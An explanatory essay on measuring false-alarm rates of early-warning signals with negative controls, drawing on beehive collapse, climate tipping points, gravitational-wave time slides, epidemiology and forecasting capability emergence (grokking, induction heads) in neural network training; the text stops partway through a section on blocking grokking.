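# Negative Controls and False-Alarm Rates for Early-Warning Signals

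## What is an early-warning signal, and what counts as a false alarm?

An early-warning signal is a measurable change in a system that tends to come before a larger, often abrupt change. Ecologists look for these signals in lakes and forests, climate scientists in records of ice and ocean, medical researchers in patients, and, more recently, AI researchers in neural networks that are about to gain a new ability. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, counted 229 papers since 2004 that applied early warnings to real data, 43.6% of them in ecology and 22.6% in health.

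A false alarm is a warning given when no event follows. To count false alarms, a forecaster needs cases in which nothing happened. These can be hard to find because researchers tend to start from a collapse or breakthrough and work backwards. One remedy is the *negative control*, a case chosen or built so that a sound method should find no warning signal in it.

### A hundred hives

Suppose a beekeeper puts a thermometer in each of 100 hives and watches them for 100 days. Twenty colonies collapse and 80 survive. (The numbers are invented.)

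Each hive's 100 days make up one *run*. The *event* is the collapse, and the beekeeper has to decide beforehand how to date it, for example as the first day with fewer than a thousand bees left. The *precursor* is a measurable change that normally comes before the event; here it might be widening swings in hive temperature. A warning rule raises an *alarm* when the swings pass a set threshold. The *lead time* is the time from the alarm to the event. A *miss* is a collapse with no alarm before it.

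The 80 surviving hives are *negative runs*, and any alarm on one of them is a false alarm. Unless another unit is stated, the *false-alarm rate* is the share of negative runs on which the rule raises an alarm. If it raises an alarm on 8 of the 80, the rate is 10%. The share of alarms that are false is a different number. If the rule also raises an alarm on 15 of the 20 hives that collapse, 8 of its 23 alarms (35%) are false. That share depends on how common collapse is, so it can change even when the rule stays the same.

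A surviving hive is a negative run but a rather weak control, since the colony might have been close to collapse and recovered. A thermometer in an empty hive box would be a better control because there is no colony to collapse, so an alarm there means the rule is responding to the weather.

### Why successes alone prove nothing

If the beekeeper instead used a rule that raised an alarm for every hive on the first day, it would catch all 20 collapses with the longest possible lead time. It would also raise an alarm for all 80 survivors, so its false-alarm rate would be 100%. Anyone who examined only the collapsed colonies would miss these false alarms and find a perfect record.

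Less extreme rules face the same trade-off, since lowering the threshold catches more collapses but also triggers alarms in more of the healthy hives. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, proposed showing this trade-off with a receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of events caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. The always-alarm rule sits in the corner where both are 100%. Rules that alarm at random fall on the diagonal, and a signal is useful only to the extent that its curve rises above that line.

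Many published studies test whether a signal appears before a known tipping point, but not how often it appears without one. Of the studies that Dakos and colleagues reviewed, 67.8% reported that the early warning had performed well and 3.4% that it had failed, with the rest mixed or inconclusive. Dakos and colleagues distrust the high success rate because negative results are less likely to be published, and because most of the studies looked for a warning in hindsight, in systems already known to have tipped. A high success rate in such systems is compatible with almost any false-alarm rate.

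Studying only systems that collapsed can also make warning signals appear to work when they don't, as Boettiger and Hastings showed in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012). They simulated animal populations that die out if they fall below a critical size, and held every parameter constant so that nothing was pushing the populations towards a tipping point. Some crashed anyway, by chance. Just before crashing, many of the 266 crashed populations showed stronger upward trends in two standard warning statistics, variance and autocorrelation, than otherwise identical populations that survived. This happens because a population with a strong pull back to its stable size can cross the threshold only through a quick series of steps in the same direction, which looks like a trend.

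By the beekeeper's definitions, those alarms were not false, because a collapse did follow. Boettiger and Hastings consider this argument and reject it, because at the time of the forecast these populations were still unlikely to crash and were not undergoing the slow loss of stability that the statistics are meant to detect. The disagreement is over whether the event to be predicted is the collapse or the approach to a tipping point. Either choice is defensible, but a forecaster who doesn't choose before seeing the data can count the same alarm as either true or false. Boettiger and Hastings recommend replicated experiments in which every run counts, whether or not it collapsed.

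### A rate per what?

Suppose the beekeeper's rule checks each hive four times a day and can sound more than once per hive. Over 100 days, the 80 surviving hives get 32,000 checks, and the rule sounds at 40 of them, all in the same 8 hives. The false-alarm rate is 8 in 80, or 10%, per run and 40 in 32,000, or 0.125%, per check. Measured by time, it is one false alarm for every 200 days of watching a single hive. All three rates describe the same record, but a reader who saw only the per-check rate might think the rule was nearly flawless.

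We also can't convert one of these rates into another without more information. If the 40 alarms had fallen independently across all the checks, a surviving hive would have had a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.00125)^400, about 39%, of at least one alarm. The actual figure was 10% because the alarms clustered. Such clustering is common because each reading of a warning statistic shares much of its data with the one before.

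The per-run rate also depends on how long a run lasts and how often the rule checks. If alarms are independent, doubling the length of the season would raise the per-run rate from 39% to 63%. So a rate measured on short runs does not apply to long ones, even with the same rule and hives.

In AI training, a check corresponds to a *checkpoint*, a moment when researchers save or evaluate the partly trained network. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, allows a warning rule at most one alarm per training run and defines the false-alarm rate as the fraction of negative runs that trigger an alarm. The run is probably the natural unit for someone deciding whether to halt expensive training, but a team that watches one system for years would care more about alarms per month.

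### Critical slowing down

The beekeeper's precursor has a theory behind it. As a system nears certain kinds of tipping point, the forces that restore it after a disturbance weaken and it recovers more slowly, which is called *critical slowing down*. Dakos and colleagues compare the system to a ball in a well whose sides grow shallower, so that the ball takes longer to roll back after the same push. Slower recovery should raise two statistics. Autocorrelation, the correlation between one measurement and the next, rises because the system has not recovered from one disturbance when the next arrives. Variance rises because the effects of the disturbances accumulate. In the simplest model, each deviation from equilibrium equals a fraction *a* of the previous deviation plus fresh noise of variance σ². The autocorrelation is then *a* and the variance is σ²/(1 − *a*²), so as *a* climbs from 0.5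 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples, from 1.33σ² to 5.26σ². The theory does not cover every abrupt change, since a sudden shock can tip a system that showed no slowing. Some smooth, reversible changes also produce the same increases in autocorrelation and variance.

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) showed that, in standard models of a bee colony, a rising death rate among foraging bees leads to the kind of tipping point that critical slowing down should precede. Detecting the slowing in noisy data required longer and denser records than practical monitoring usually yields. The expected trends did appear in measured hive temperatures, but they were poor at distinguishing colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in mean temperature did slightly better, though still modestly.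 If the study had looked only at collapsed colonies, the trends might well have been mistaken for a successful warning.

### Grokking and induction heads

For a neural network, a run is one complete training. A program adjusts the network's internal weights in many small steps to reduce the *loss*, a measure of its prediction error. A particular ability often appears suddenly while the loss declines smoothly, and that appearance is the event.

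*Grokking* is one such event. The network first memorises its training examples but does poorly on unseen ones, then much later becomes good at those too. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, trained a small network on addition modulo 97 (keep only the remainder after dividing by 97). In one run, it was nearly perfect on its training examples within 300 steps but needed about 7,000 to do as well on unseen ones. Researchers first saw grokking in artificial arithmetic tasks like this one, and Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, found that it also occurs on other kinds of data, though less dramatically.

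The other event concerns *induction heads*. Transformers, the usual design for language models, contain many attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where the head raises the probability that the next word is "sat".

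This takes two heads in successive layers. The first, a *previous-token head*, records at each position the token (a word or piece of a word) just before it. At "sat", for example, it records that "cat" came before. When "cat" appears again, the second head, called the induction head, finds the position whose recorded previous token matches the current one and copies the token at that position, "sat". A network with a single attention layer cannot build this circuit in the ordinary way.

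Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form early in training, during a short phase when the loss also shows a bump. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, also saw the heads emerge together with an abrupt change in the loss. A bump that coincides with the heads' formation gives no lead time, so the loss is a doubtful way to forecast the event, though it is a good way to date it.

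The previous-token head is a more promising precursor. It comes first in the order of layers, and Howe reports that it also forms first during training. Howe's work is a single-author preprint on small models. Its pre-registration (the predictions and rules fixed before the data existed) is in Howe's own repository, and there seems to be no independent replication. In Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints, the previous-token score had reached 0.37 after about 1.07 billion tokens of training text, roughly ten times its baseline, while the induction score was 0.019. By the next checkpoint examined, the induction score had risen to 0.93. An early checkpoint of OLMo-2, another open model, also had the precursor but not the ability.

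Howe first dated the event to the point at which a run reached half of its own maximum score, but a single late outlier in one model spoiled that criterion. Howe replaced it with a fixed threshold, which requires the model's advantage in predicting repeated text to reach 2 nats (a logarithmic unit) at two consecutive evaluations. The simplest version of the warning rule triggers an alarm when the previous-token score in the first layer reaches 0.10.

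### Earlier warnings in AI training

Earlier work had tried to anticipate these events without scoring alarms. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, predict when induction heads form from two settings that engineers choose before training begins. These are the batch size *B*, the number of text passages the network processes at each update, and the context size *C*, the length of each passage in tokens. With *U* for the number of updates until the heads form and *T* for a fitted constant, their law is

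*U* = *T* / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

Doubling the batch size cuts the wait by about 23%, and doubling the context size cuts it by about 35%. Model size made no significant difference. The logarithms of the predicted and observed times had a correlation of 0.98.

This is a strong result for planning, but the formula predicts the same time for every run with the same settings. Howe trained 30 runs with identical settings and different random starting points, and the event came anywhere between step 5,650 and step 7,400. Citing a 2025 version by Aoyama and Wilcox, Howe also lists bigram statistics (how often pairs of tokens recur) among the predictors of timing. The timing equation in the 2026 version omits them, and there they affect whether the heads form. Aoyama and colleagues also trained networks that never formed induction heads, for instance with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. These are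 negative runs, but they can't be used to test for false alarms because the formula uses only the settings and gives no alarm during a run.

Hennick and Corlouer's *From density matrices to phase transitions in deep learning* (2026) takes its indicators from physics. According to Howe, the paper derives spectral warning signs in four settings with abrupt transitions, but does not report lead times, a false-alarm rate, or any comparison with simpler rules.

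The older paper by Notsawo and colleagues aimed to spare researchers long training runs that would never grok. Across a grid of training settings, they mapped how strongly the loss oscillates in the first 400 steps and compared this with a map of accuracy on held-out examples at step 10,000. The two maps look alike. Howe describes the method as a classifier of whether grokking will occur, but that overstates the result, which rests on the resemblance between the maps and not on a threshold with a count of errors. Notsawo and colleagues also note that high learning rates (larger adjustments at each step) can strengthen the oscillations without leading to grokking, so they could have counted false alarms.

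The runs that did not grok raise a harder problem. Notsawo and colleagues fitted a curve for the step at which grokking normally occurs, given the amount of training data, and stopped waiting for it 1,000 steps after that point. They concede that a run they gave up on might still have grokked later. Howe calls a run *budget-censored* if it stopped before an event that more training would have produced. An alarm on such a run would be correct but is counted as false, and nobody can tell from the log alone whether the run would eventually have grokked.

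## How do other fields make cases in which no warning should sound?

A training run that stopped early makes a poor negative because the event might have happened if the run had continued. Ecologists, climate scientists, physicists and epidemiologists avoid this problem by constructing cases in which the event cannot happen, or in which any apparent sign of it can only be a coincidence. Every such method keeps some features of the real data and destroys others. A false-alarm rate measured on constructed cases therefore accounts for the features that the method kept, but may not hold where other features matter.

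### Simulating a system that stays stable

One method is to write equations for a system with no tipping point ahead of it, simulate it many times, and count the alarms. Statisticians call such equations a *null model*. The equations don't allow an event, so the forecaster knows that none is coming. But the simulated data lack anything the equations leave out, such as seasons or faulty sensors.

Boettiger and Hastings used this method in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, starting from three records of systems heading for an abrupt change. The first has 40 data points from a simulated population in an increasingly toxic environment. The second has 16 points from a laboratory population of water fleas that experimenters were pushing towards a crash. The third has 121 points from an Antarctic ice core and covers a past glaciation event.

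They fitted two models to each record. In the null model, a constant pull draws the system back to a fixed level while random noise pushes it away:

d*X* = *r*(*θ* − *X*) d*t* + *σ* d*B*

Here *X* is the state of the system (such as population size), *θ* is the level it returns to, *r* is the strength of the pull back to *θ*, and *σ* d*B* is the random push over a short time d*t*. In the other model, the pull weakens steadily and reaches zero at a tipping point.

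Boettiger and Hastings simulated 500 new series from each of two fitted models, one stable and one deteriorating. They used the stable series to measure how often a rule gives a false alarm and the deteriorating series to measure how often it catches a real approach to a tipping point. They compared two statistics. The first was the upward trend in variance, measured in a window that slides along the series, and the second was a likelihood comparison, which measures how much better the deteriorating model fits a series than the stable model does.

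| Record | False alarms at 90% detection: variance | False alarms at 90% detection: likelihood | Detection at 5% false alarms: variance | Detection at 5% false alarms: likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 49% | 55% | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 81% | 35% | 5.0% | 34% |
| Ice core | 93% | 0% | 5.4% | 100% |

On the ice core, the variance trend did slightly worse than random alarms, which would give a 90% false-alarm rate at 90% detection. The likelihood comparison did much better on two of the three records. On the simulated population, it caught far more tipping points when the false-alarm rate was 5%, but gave slightly more false alarms when detection was 90%.

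Even these figures probably overstate how well the statistics would perform on real data. All the test series came from the two models used in the likelihood comparison, and Boettiger and Hastings describe the set-up as a best case for both statistics. The 0% for the ice core means that none of 500 simulated series gave a false alarm, but a real ice core could contain disturbances that neither model describes.

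The threshold mattered just as much in *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, which combined several warning statistics into one measure. With a threshold of one standard deviation, warnings appeared up to 16 days before the tipping point, but more than half of the cases that should have given no warning gave false positives. With two standard deviations, false positives fell to about 10%, and true positives reached at most 65%.

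### Testing a trend against surrogate series

A forecaster who has no credible model of the system can build negatives from the observed record by generating *surrogate series*. These are artificial time series that keep chosen statistics of the real series but remove the feature under test. For early-warning signals, that feature is a change in the fluctuations over time.

The crudest way to make a case in which no warning should sound is to shuffle the data points. Shuffling keeps every value, and therefore the mean and variance, but destroys the order. Boettiger and Hastings object that this removes natural autocorrelation. Today's temperature resembles yesterday's even in a stable climate, so a shuffled series doesn't look like a healthy system, and normal autocorrelation in real data can be mistaken for a warning.

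An autoregressive surrogate keeps some of that memory. The forecaster fits a model in which each value depends on a few earlier ones plus fresh noise, then generates new series from it with the coefficients held constant. These series have the typical spread and short-term memory of the original, but neither changes systematically over time. The new series also lose anything a linear model can't represent, such as occasional large bursts.

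*Phase randomisation* keeps memory at all time scales. A Fourier transform rewrites the series as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase (its position along the time axis). The forecaster keeps the strengths, replaces the phases with random ones, and adds the waves back together to make a surrogate. Autocorrelation depends only on the strengths, so the surrogate has the same overall autocorrelation as the original. But if the original had slow, wide swings concentrated near its end, the surrogate no longer has them concentrated there. *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* (Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 such surrogates for each test.

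Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, work through a complete test with autoregressive surrogates. Their data come from a simulated plant population in which grazing increases over 1,000 time steps until the population collapses at about step 970. The test for rising autocorrelation goes as follows:

1. They dropped everything after step 970 and subtracted a smoothed version of the series, leaving only the fluctuations around its slow decline.
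2. They slid a window of 485 points along the fluctuations and computed the autocorrelation at each position.
3. They measured the trend in these autocorrelations with *Kendall's τ*. This statistic compares every pair of windows, and subtracts the share of pairs in which the later value is lower from the share in which it is higher. An unbroken rise gives 1 and the absence of a trend gives about 0. Here τ was 0.944, so the later window had the higher autocorrelation in about 97% of pairs.
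4. They fitted an autoregressive model (of a type that also carries over recent noise) to the fluctuations and generated 1,000 surrogates of the same length.
5. They repeated steps 2 and 3 on every surrogate and counted how many had a τ at least as high as the original.

The *P-value* is the share of surrogates as extreme as the original. Here it was at most 0.001, or one surrogate in 1,000.

The surrogates are necessary because neighbouring windows share all but one of their points, so the autocorrelation drifts slowly from window to window and can rise for a long stretch by chance. One of the stable series that Boettiger and Hastings simulated had a τ of 0.7. A textbook significance test for Kendall's τ assumes independent observations, so with enough data almost any series would show a significant trend.

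The other two statistics did less well on the same data. With the same window and smoothing, the trend in standard deviation had a P-value of 0.073, although it was significant at most other settings. The trend in skewness, a measure of how lopsided the fluctuations are, had a P-value of 0.8. Only one of the three statistics was therefore significant at the conventional 0.05 level with the chosen settings, even though the researchers had driven the simulation over a tipping point.

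A forecaster can turn this test into a warning rule by setting the alarm at the τ that only 5% of surrogates exceed. The rule then has a 5% false-alarm rate on series that behave like the surrogates, but it may have a different rate on real systems that stay stable. Dakos and colleagues caution in their 2012 guide that the conclusion depends on which null model the forecaster picks.

### Warnings from harmless changes

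Some systems with no tipping point reliably trigger warnings. In *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, Jäger and Füllsack (2019) added random noise to 12 smooth curves, six of growth and six of decay. The noise had a constant size in half of the tests and was proportional to the curve's value in the other half. They counted a warning when both standard deviation and autocorrelation rose clearly and stayed high until the end. This happened in 11 of the 24 combinations of curve and noise type in the paper's tables (the text gives the total as 22).

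The shape of the curves explains most of this. Within a window, a sloping curve spreads the values out, which raises the standard deviation. It also puts neighbouring points on the same side of the window's average, which raises the autocorrelation. Both statistics rise as the curve steepens. With noise of constant size, the seven curves that gave warnings were the ones that steepen over most or all of their length, such as quadratic growth, while straight lines and flattening curves gave no warnings.

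All three detrending methods that Jäger and Füllsack used removed every one of these false positives, while rescaling the data removed none. They then detrended the record of global surface temperature, where standard deviation and autocorrelation had both been rising. The rise disappeared, and they conclude that it had been a false positive. That conclusion is weaker than the one about the curves, which were designed to have no tipping points, because the climate may have some.

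They also leave open whether detrending can remove true warnings, and there is some reason to think it can. When Dakos and colleagues, in their 2012 guide, used a smoothing curve that followed the data too closely, the trend in standard deviation turned negative even though the system did collapse.

Nor does detrending remove every harmless cause. Rietkerk and colleagues subtract a linear trend within each window and test against phase-randomised surrogates. They still obtained significant warnings (P < 0.01) from artificial climate records in which nothing was slowing down:

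- When they drew more and more data points towards the present and interpolated between them, variance rose, because interpolation had smoothed the sparse early part.
- When they averaged a growing number of noisy records, autocorrelation rose, because averaging cancelled more of the noise.
- When they recorded a rising variable only above a threshold, as an ice core records melting only above freezing point, variance and autocorrelation both rose.

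All three changes are common in real climate data. A phase-randomised surrogate has constant statistics, so the test can reject it as easily when the measurements change as when the climate does.

Real slowing can also be harmless. Rietkerk and colleagues simulated a simple model of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of ocean currents that carries warm water north. As more fresh water enters, the circulation collapses abruptly if one feedback is strong, but changes smoothly and reversibly if it is weak. Variance, autocorrelation and a third measure of slowing all rose significantly in both versions. In the smooth version, the rise correctly indicates slower recovery, but no tipping point follows.

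Testing many places at once creates another difficulty. In a climate simulation of the years 1120 to 1270, a period with a very large volcanic eruption, Rietkerk and colleagues found significant variance trends over 24% of the Earth's surface. If places were independent, a limit of P < 0.05 would produce such trends over about 5% of the surface by chance. But neighbouring places share much of their weather, so chance trends appear in large patches. Allowing for this, they calculated that the affected area would have to exceed 30% to be significant overall. For a calmer period the figure was 13%.

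### What a rejected null hypothesis shows

A small P-value means that the observed trend would be rare if the null model, usually unchanging noise, were true. It is good evidence against that model, but it doesn't show that a tipping point is near, since a new measuring instrument or a smooth transition could have produced the same trend. A P-value of 0.05 also doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance of tipping.

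Boettiger and Hastings compare the last mistake to the *prosecutor's fallacy*, which is named after court cases such as *People v. Collins* (1968), where a mathematics instructor testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The lower courts convicted a man who matched. The Supreme Court of California reversed the decision because a small chance that an innocent person matches doesn't mean that someone who matches is unlikely to be innocent. In a large population, several innocent people may fit the description.

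Early-warning researchers commit the prosecutor's fallacy when they treat the probability of a warning before a tipping point as the probability of a tipping point after a warning. Selecting records because they ended in collapse makes this error worse. A researcher who searched historical records for chance collapses like those Boettiger and Hastings simulated would often find rising variance and autocorrelation, and mistakenly conclude that the environment had been deteriorating.

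Cutting off each record before the final plunge would help in principle, but nobody can tell from real data exactly where the plunge began. Boettiger and Hastings had more success with a more specific test. They fitted their tipping-point model to each of the 266 populations that had crashed by chance, and the estimated drift towards a tipping point did not differ from zero in any of them. The model requires the particular pattern that theory predicts, not just a general increase in variance or autocorrelation. They caution that this approach may still be affected by the bias.

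Rietkerk and colleagues propose using Bayes' theorem to get from one probability to the other:

odds of a tipping point after the warning = (probability of the warning if a tipping point is near ÷ probability of the warning if none is near) × odds before the warning

They illustrate it with the ocean model, using 1,000 simulated series that approach a tipping point and 1,000 that change smoothly. Suppose autocorrelation in a real record rises with a τ of 0.3, which is significant against surrogates at P < 0.05. A τ of 0.3 was about a fifth as likely in the series approaching a tipping point as in the smooth ones (a ratio of 0.191). If experts had thought a tipping point half as likely as a smooth change, this significant warning would lower the odds of a tipping point from 0.5 to 0.0955, and the probability from 33% to 8.7%.

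Rietkerk and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration and draw no conclusion about the real ocean. A τ other than 0.3 could also have given a very different ratio. But the calculation shows why negatives matter so much, because the ratio's denominator is the probability of the warning when no tipping point is near, and a forecaster can estimate that only from cases where none is near. Those cases should include the harmless changes most likely to occur in practice, since unchanging noise is often the easiest alternative to reject.

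Failing to reject the null hypothesis does not rule out an approaching tipping point either. In the bee-colony simulations by Proverbio and colleagues, one year of data showed no lasting significant trend at any sampling frequency, although the colony was approaching its tipping point. In a 10,000-day simulation, significant trends took about 1,600 days, or more than four years, to appear.

### Shifting the clocks of gravitational-wave detectors

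Physicists who search for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space from events such as the merger of two black holes, make negatives out of real noise. A wave reaches detectors in different places at almost the same time, whereas a disturbance at one site usually leaves the others unaffected. The physicists want to know how often unrelated disturbances coincide by chance and look like a wave.

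Physicists can't block gravitational waves to measure how often their detectors would raise false alarms without them. *A Search For Gravitational Waves from Perturbed Black Hole Ringdowns* (2009) describes the usual alternative, the *time slide*. Each detector produces a list of triggers, the moments when its data resembled a signal. The physicists shift one list in time by much more than the length of a signal plus the time light takes to travel between the sites, then look for coincidences as usual. Triggers from the same wave no longer line up, so any coincidence is accidental. They move triggers shifted past the end of the list to the beginning, which keeps the amount of data the same, and repeat the procedure with many different shifts.

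*Systematic errors in estimation of gravitational-wave candidate significance* (2016) gives the false-alarm rate as *n* / *T*, where *n* is the number of accidental coincidences that rank above the candidate and *T* is the total duration of the shifted data. In *Leveraging waveform complexity for confident detection of gravitational waves* (2015), physicists created 30,000 shifted data sets from the US detectors at Hanford and Livingston. The sets totaled 1,896 years of data, or about 23 days each, and contained 500 coincidences above the chosen threshold, roughly one every 3.8 years. If we count each shifted data set as a negative run, that is an average of one alarm per 60 runs.

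Smaller time shifts make it possible to measure lower false-alarm rates. *Improving the Detection of Gravitational-Wave Signals in Real Time* (2025) reports that 15 days of data, shifted in steps of 0.1 seconds, are enough to measure a rate of one false alarm per 200,000 years.

The 200,000 years all come from the same 15 days, so a rare kind of disturbance that didn't occur in those days won't appear in any of the shifted data sets. *On the background estimation by time slides* (2009) shows that the precision of the estimate stops improving after a certain number of shifts, because further shifts only rearrange the same triggers. The limit depends on how often each detector triggers and how close together two triggers must be to count as a coincidence.

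Time slides keep each detector's real noise, including its unusual bursts, but destroy the timing between detectors. This works well when the detectors are far apart, but less well when they are at the same site and may both pick up the same passing lorry. Shifting their data stops these shared disturbances from lining up, just as it does with real waves. *A Search For Gravitational Waves from Perturbed Black Hole Ringdowns* points out that this makes the estimated false-alarm rate too low.

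Observatories that have not been built have no real noise to shift, so researchers have to simulate it. In *GW-FALCON*, Papigkiotis, Vardakas and Stergioulas (2026) trained neural networks to recognise an approaching merger involving a neutron star tens to hundreds of seconds before it happens. The networks are meant for two planned observatories, the Einstein Telescope and Cosmic Explorer, and the negatives are noise simulated from their designs. The false-alarm probability was at most a few percent for the Einstein Telescope and well below 1% for Cosmic Explorer. But the simulated noise was Gaussian, meaning its values follow a bell curve, in which large bursts are extremely rare. Papigkiotis and colleagues leave the effect of real detector glitches to later work, and the rates may well rise when the observatories begin operating.

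### Negative controls in epidemiology

Laboratory biologists routinely repeat an experiment without its essential ingredient. If the result still appears, something else must be causing it. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010), in *Negative Controls*, urged epidemiologists to take the same precaution in studies that observe people without assigning treatments.

If older people who get a flu vaccine die less often in winter than those who don't, the vaccine might be protecting them, or healthier people might be more likely to get vaccinated. Epidemiologists call the second possibility confounding. One check for it is a *negative-control outcome*, something that the vaccine can't affect but general health can, such as injuries from falls. If vaccinated people also have fewer falls, the two groups probably differed in health from the start. Another check is a *negative-control exposure*,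 such as a tetanus booster, which can't prevent flu but which the same health-conscious people might seek out. If people with a recent booster also die less often from flu, confounding is again the likely reason.

These controls remove the causal link under study but keep the habits, health differences and record-keeping that could produce a similar association. They work only if they are subject to the same biases as the real comparison. A link between vaccination and broken bones would therefore help detect bias from general frailty, but not bias from doctors recording flu differently in vaccinated patients. Epidemiologists have since used large sets of negative controls to recalibrate their P-values.

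Ecologists can sometimes create a negative control by intervening. The temperature data that Proverbio and colleagues analysed came from a 2018 experiment in northern Italy with ten beehives under similar conditions. Five became infested with a parasitic mite and eventually collapsed. The experimenters treated the other five against the mite, and these survived. The treated hives had the same weather, season and kind of sensor as the infested ones, so they had most of the possible causes of a false alarm without the main cause of collapse.

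Proverbio and colleagues scored each warning statistic by the area under its receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly picked collapsing case scores higher than a randomly picked surviving one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Variance had an area of 0.32 with daily temperatures and 0.53 with readings every 20 minutes. Autocorrelation had 0.48 with daily temperatures and 0.38 with the 20-minute readings. The fall in mean temperature did best, with 0.57 for daily temperatures and 0.66 for the 20-minute readings.

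Even the best statistic would have made a poor alarm. Proverbio and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated the two groups and looked for the first date on which the temperature trend stayed beyond it for at least five days. With the 20-minute readings, all ten hives met this condition. With daily readings, all five hives that survived met it, but only three of the five that collapsed did. The per-run false-alarm rate was 100% in both cases, even though the threshold was chosen using the same hives.

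Five surviving hives are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and Proverbio and colleagues treat the threshold as exploratory. They also see some promise in the timing of alarms, because those in the healthy hives tended to come closer to the date when the hive's temperature pattern shifted. But a beekeeper who receives an alarm in September doesn't yet know when that shift will come.

The likely cause is autumn cooling. Hive temperatures fall as the season changes, and most hives in both groups had a marked shift around mid-October. A surrogate test on a single hive would have missed the problem, because autumn cooling is a real trend rather than a chance fluctuation. Detecting the problem required a comparison with hives that went through the same autumn without the mites.

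## How is a training run built so that a capability cannot appear?

AI researchers can build a control by removing one thing the capability needs, keeping the rest of the training the same, and checking whether the warning signal still appears. It is hard to be sure that the capability can't appear, because a network that hasn't learned it after 50,000 rounds of training may only need more rounds.

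### Three kinds of negative run

Howe sorts negative runs by why the event did not occur. *Budget-censored* runs stopped too soon. In a *structurally blocked* run, something in the set-up keeps the capability from forming, whatever the researcher's purpose. A *manufactured* negative is a run that a researcher deliberately blocks to test a warning.

An alarm is certain to be false only if the run is blocked, meaning that the capability cannot appear in it. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, trained small transformers on SCAN, a task that translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the slowest run, the warning signal crossed its threshold at step 3,000 and the network generalised at step 115,000. If Xu had stopped that run at step 100,000, the alarm would have been counted as false, even though the network would have generalised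 with more training.

The earlier a warning comes, the more likely training is to stop between the alarm and the event. Counting budget-censored runs as negatives therefore makes early warnings look worse than last-minute ones. Excluding every unfinished run doesn't solve the problem, because it also discards real false alarms from runs that would never have produced the event. It is safer to build runs whose outcome is known in advance.

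### Blocking induction heads

Howe's language-model experiments use small transformers with two attention layers, the minimum for an induction head to form in the ordinary way. The networks learn an artificial language. Its basic form is a *bigram* language, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. Some stretches of text also repeat, and there a network with an induction head can predict the next token better than it could from those probabilities alone. Howe can remove the repetition without changing anything else, which would be difficult in English because repetition is tied to names, topics and grammar.

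Removing the repeated stretches from the training data is called *data ablation*. The network keeps both layers, and the language is otherwise the same. Individual tokens still recur by chance, but if the odds of each token following B are the same in every text, a network that has learned those odds can't predict what follows B any better by looking at what followed it last time. Copying no longer reduces the loss, so nothing in training pushes the network towards an induction head.

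*Architectural blocking* keeps the repetition but removes a layer. A previous-token head can still form in the single remaining layer, but no later head can use its output. More training can't add a layer, so the block is very firm. However, a one-layer network differs from a two-layer one in many ways besides induction, so its internal measurements may differ for reasons unrelated to the missing capability.

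Both constructions may prevent the precursor, a previous-token head, from forming as well as the capability. In a bigram language, knowing which token came before the current one doesn't help to predict the next. The head is useful there only as the first half of an induction circuit, so if a network can't complete the circuit, forming the head does little to improve its predictions. A warning based on this head may therefore not go off only because the head never forms. The runs can show that the warning doesn't respond to ordinary training noise, but not whether it would go off if the head formed and the capability did not.

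### The trap language

Howe's *trap negatives* are meant to test that. In the trap language, the next token depends on the last two tokens instead of one. In an invented example, C usually follows the pair A B, while D usually follows E B. The current token, B, is not enough to predict whether C or D comes next. A previous-token head provides the missing information by recording at B whether A or E came before. The head now reduces the loss by itself, so training builds it even when induction is blocked.

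Training on ordinary text can also produce previous-token heads for reasons unrelated to copying repeated sequences. In English, for example, the word after "of" depends a good deal on whether the word before it was "cup" or "president". Howe pre-registered the trap as an attack on the simplest version of the warning rule, which raised an alarm on all ten blocked runs.

| Construction | What Howe removes | What stays the same | Can the precursor form? |
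|---|---|---|---|
| Data ablation | Repeated stretches of text | Two layers and the odds of the language | Yes, but it has little use |
| Architectural blocking | The second attention layer | The language, including its repetition | Yes, but no later head can use it |
| Trap language | The conditions for induction | A language in which the previous token helps to predict the next | Yes, and it reduces the loss by itself |

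Two earlier trap designs failed because each gave the network another pattern to learn besides repetition, which delayed induction or left it with too little training. Howe noticed that the gap between precursor and capability widened as induction came later, and hypothesizes that the two patterns compete for the gradient, the signal that sets how each weight changes at each step. A trap language also needs unblocked runs in which the capability appears, because otherwise a researcher can't tell whether the block or the language prevented it. In the design Howe kept, the network did learn induction in unblocked runs.

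Howe had also predicted a trap within the bigram language but did not find one, which fits the explanation above. The successful traps all rely on pairs of tokens. Howe has not tried other kinds, and a previous-token head might form for a different reason in a language nobody has tested.

### Blocking grokking

Grokking is harder to block cleanly. The standard task is addition modulo 97, which has no obvious counterpart to repetition that a researcher could delete without changing the task. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) instead interfered with how the network organises its examples. The experiment tested what causes grokking, but it also produced two sets of runs in which grokking was blocked.

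The network is a one-layer transformer that trains on 30% of the 9,409 possible sums. An *epoch* is one pass through those examples. Without interference, all ten networks generalised, after a median of 19,950 epochs.

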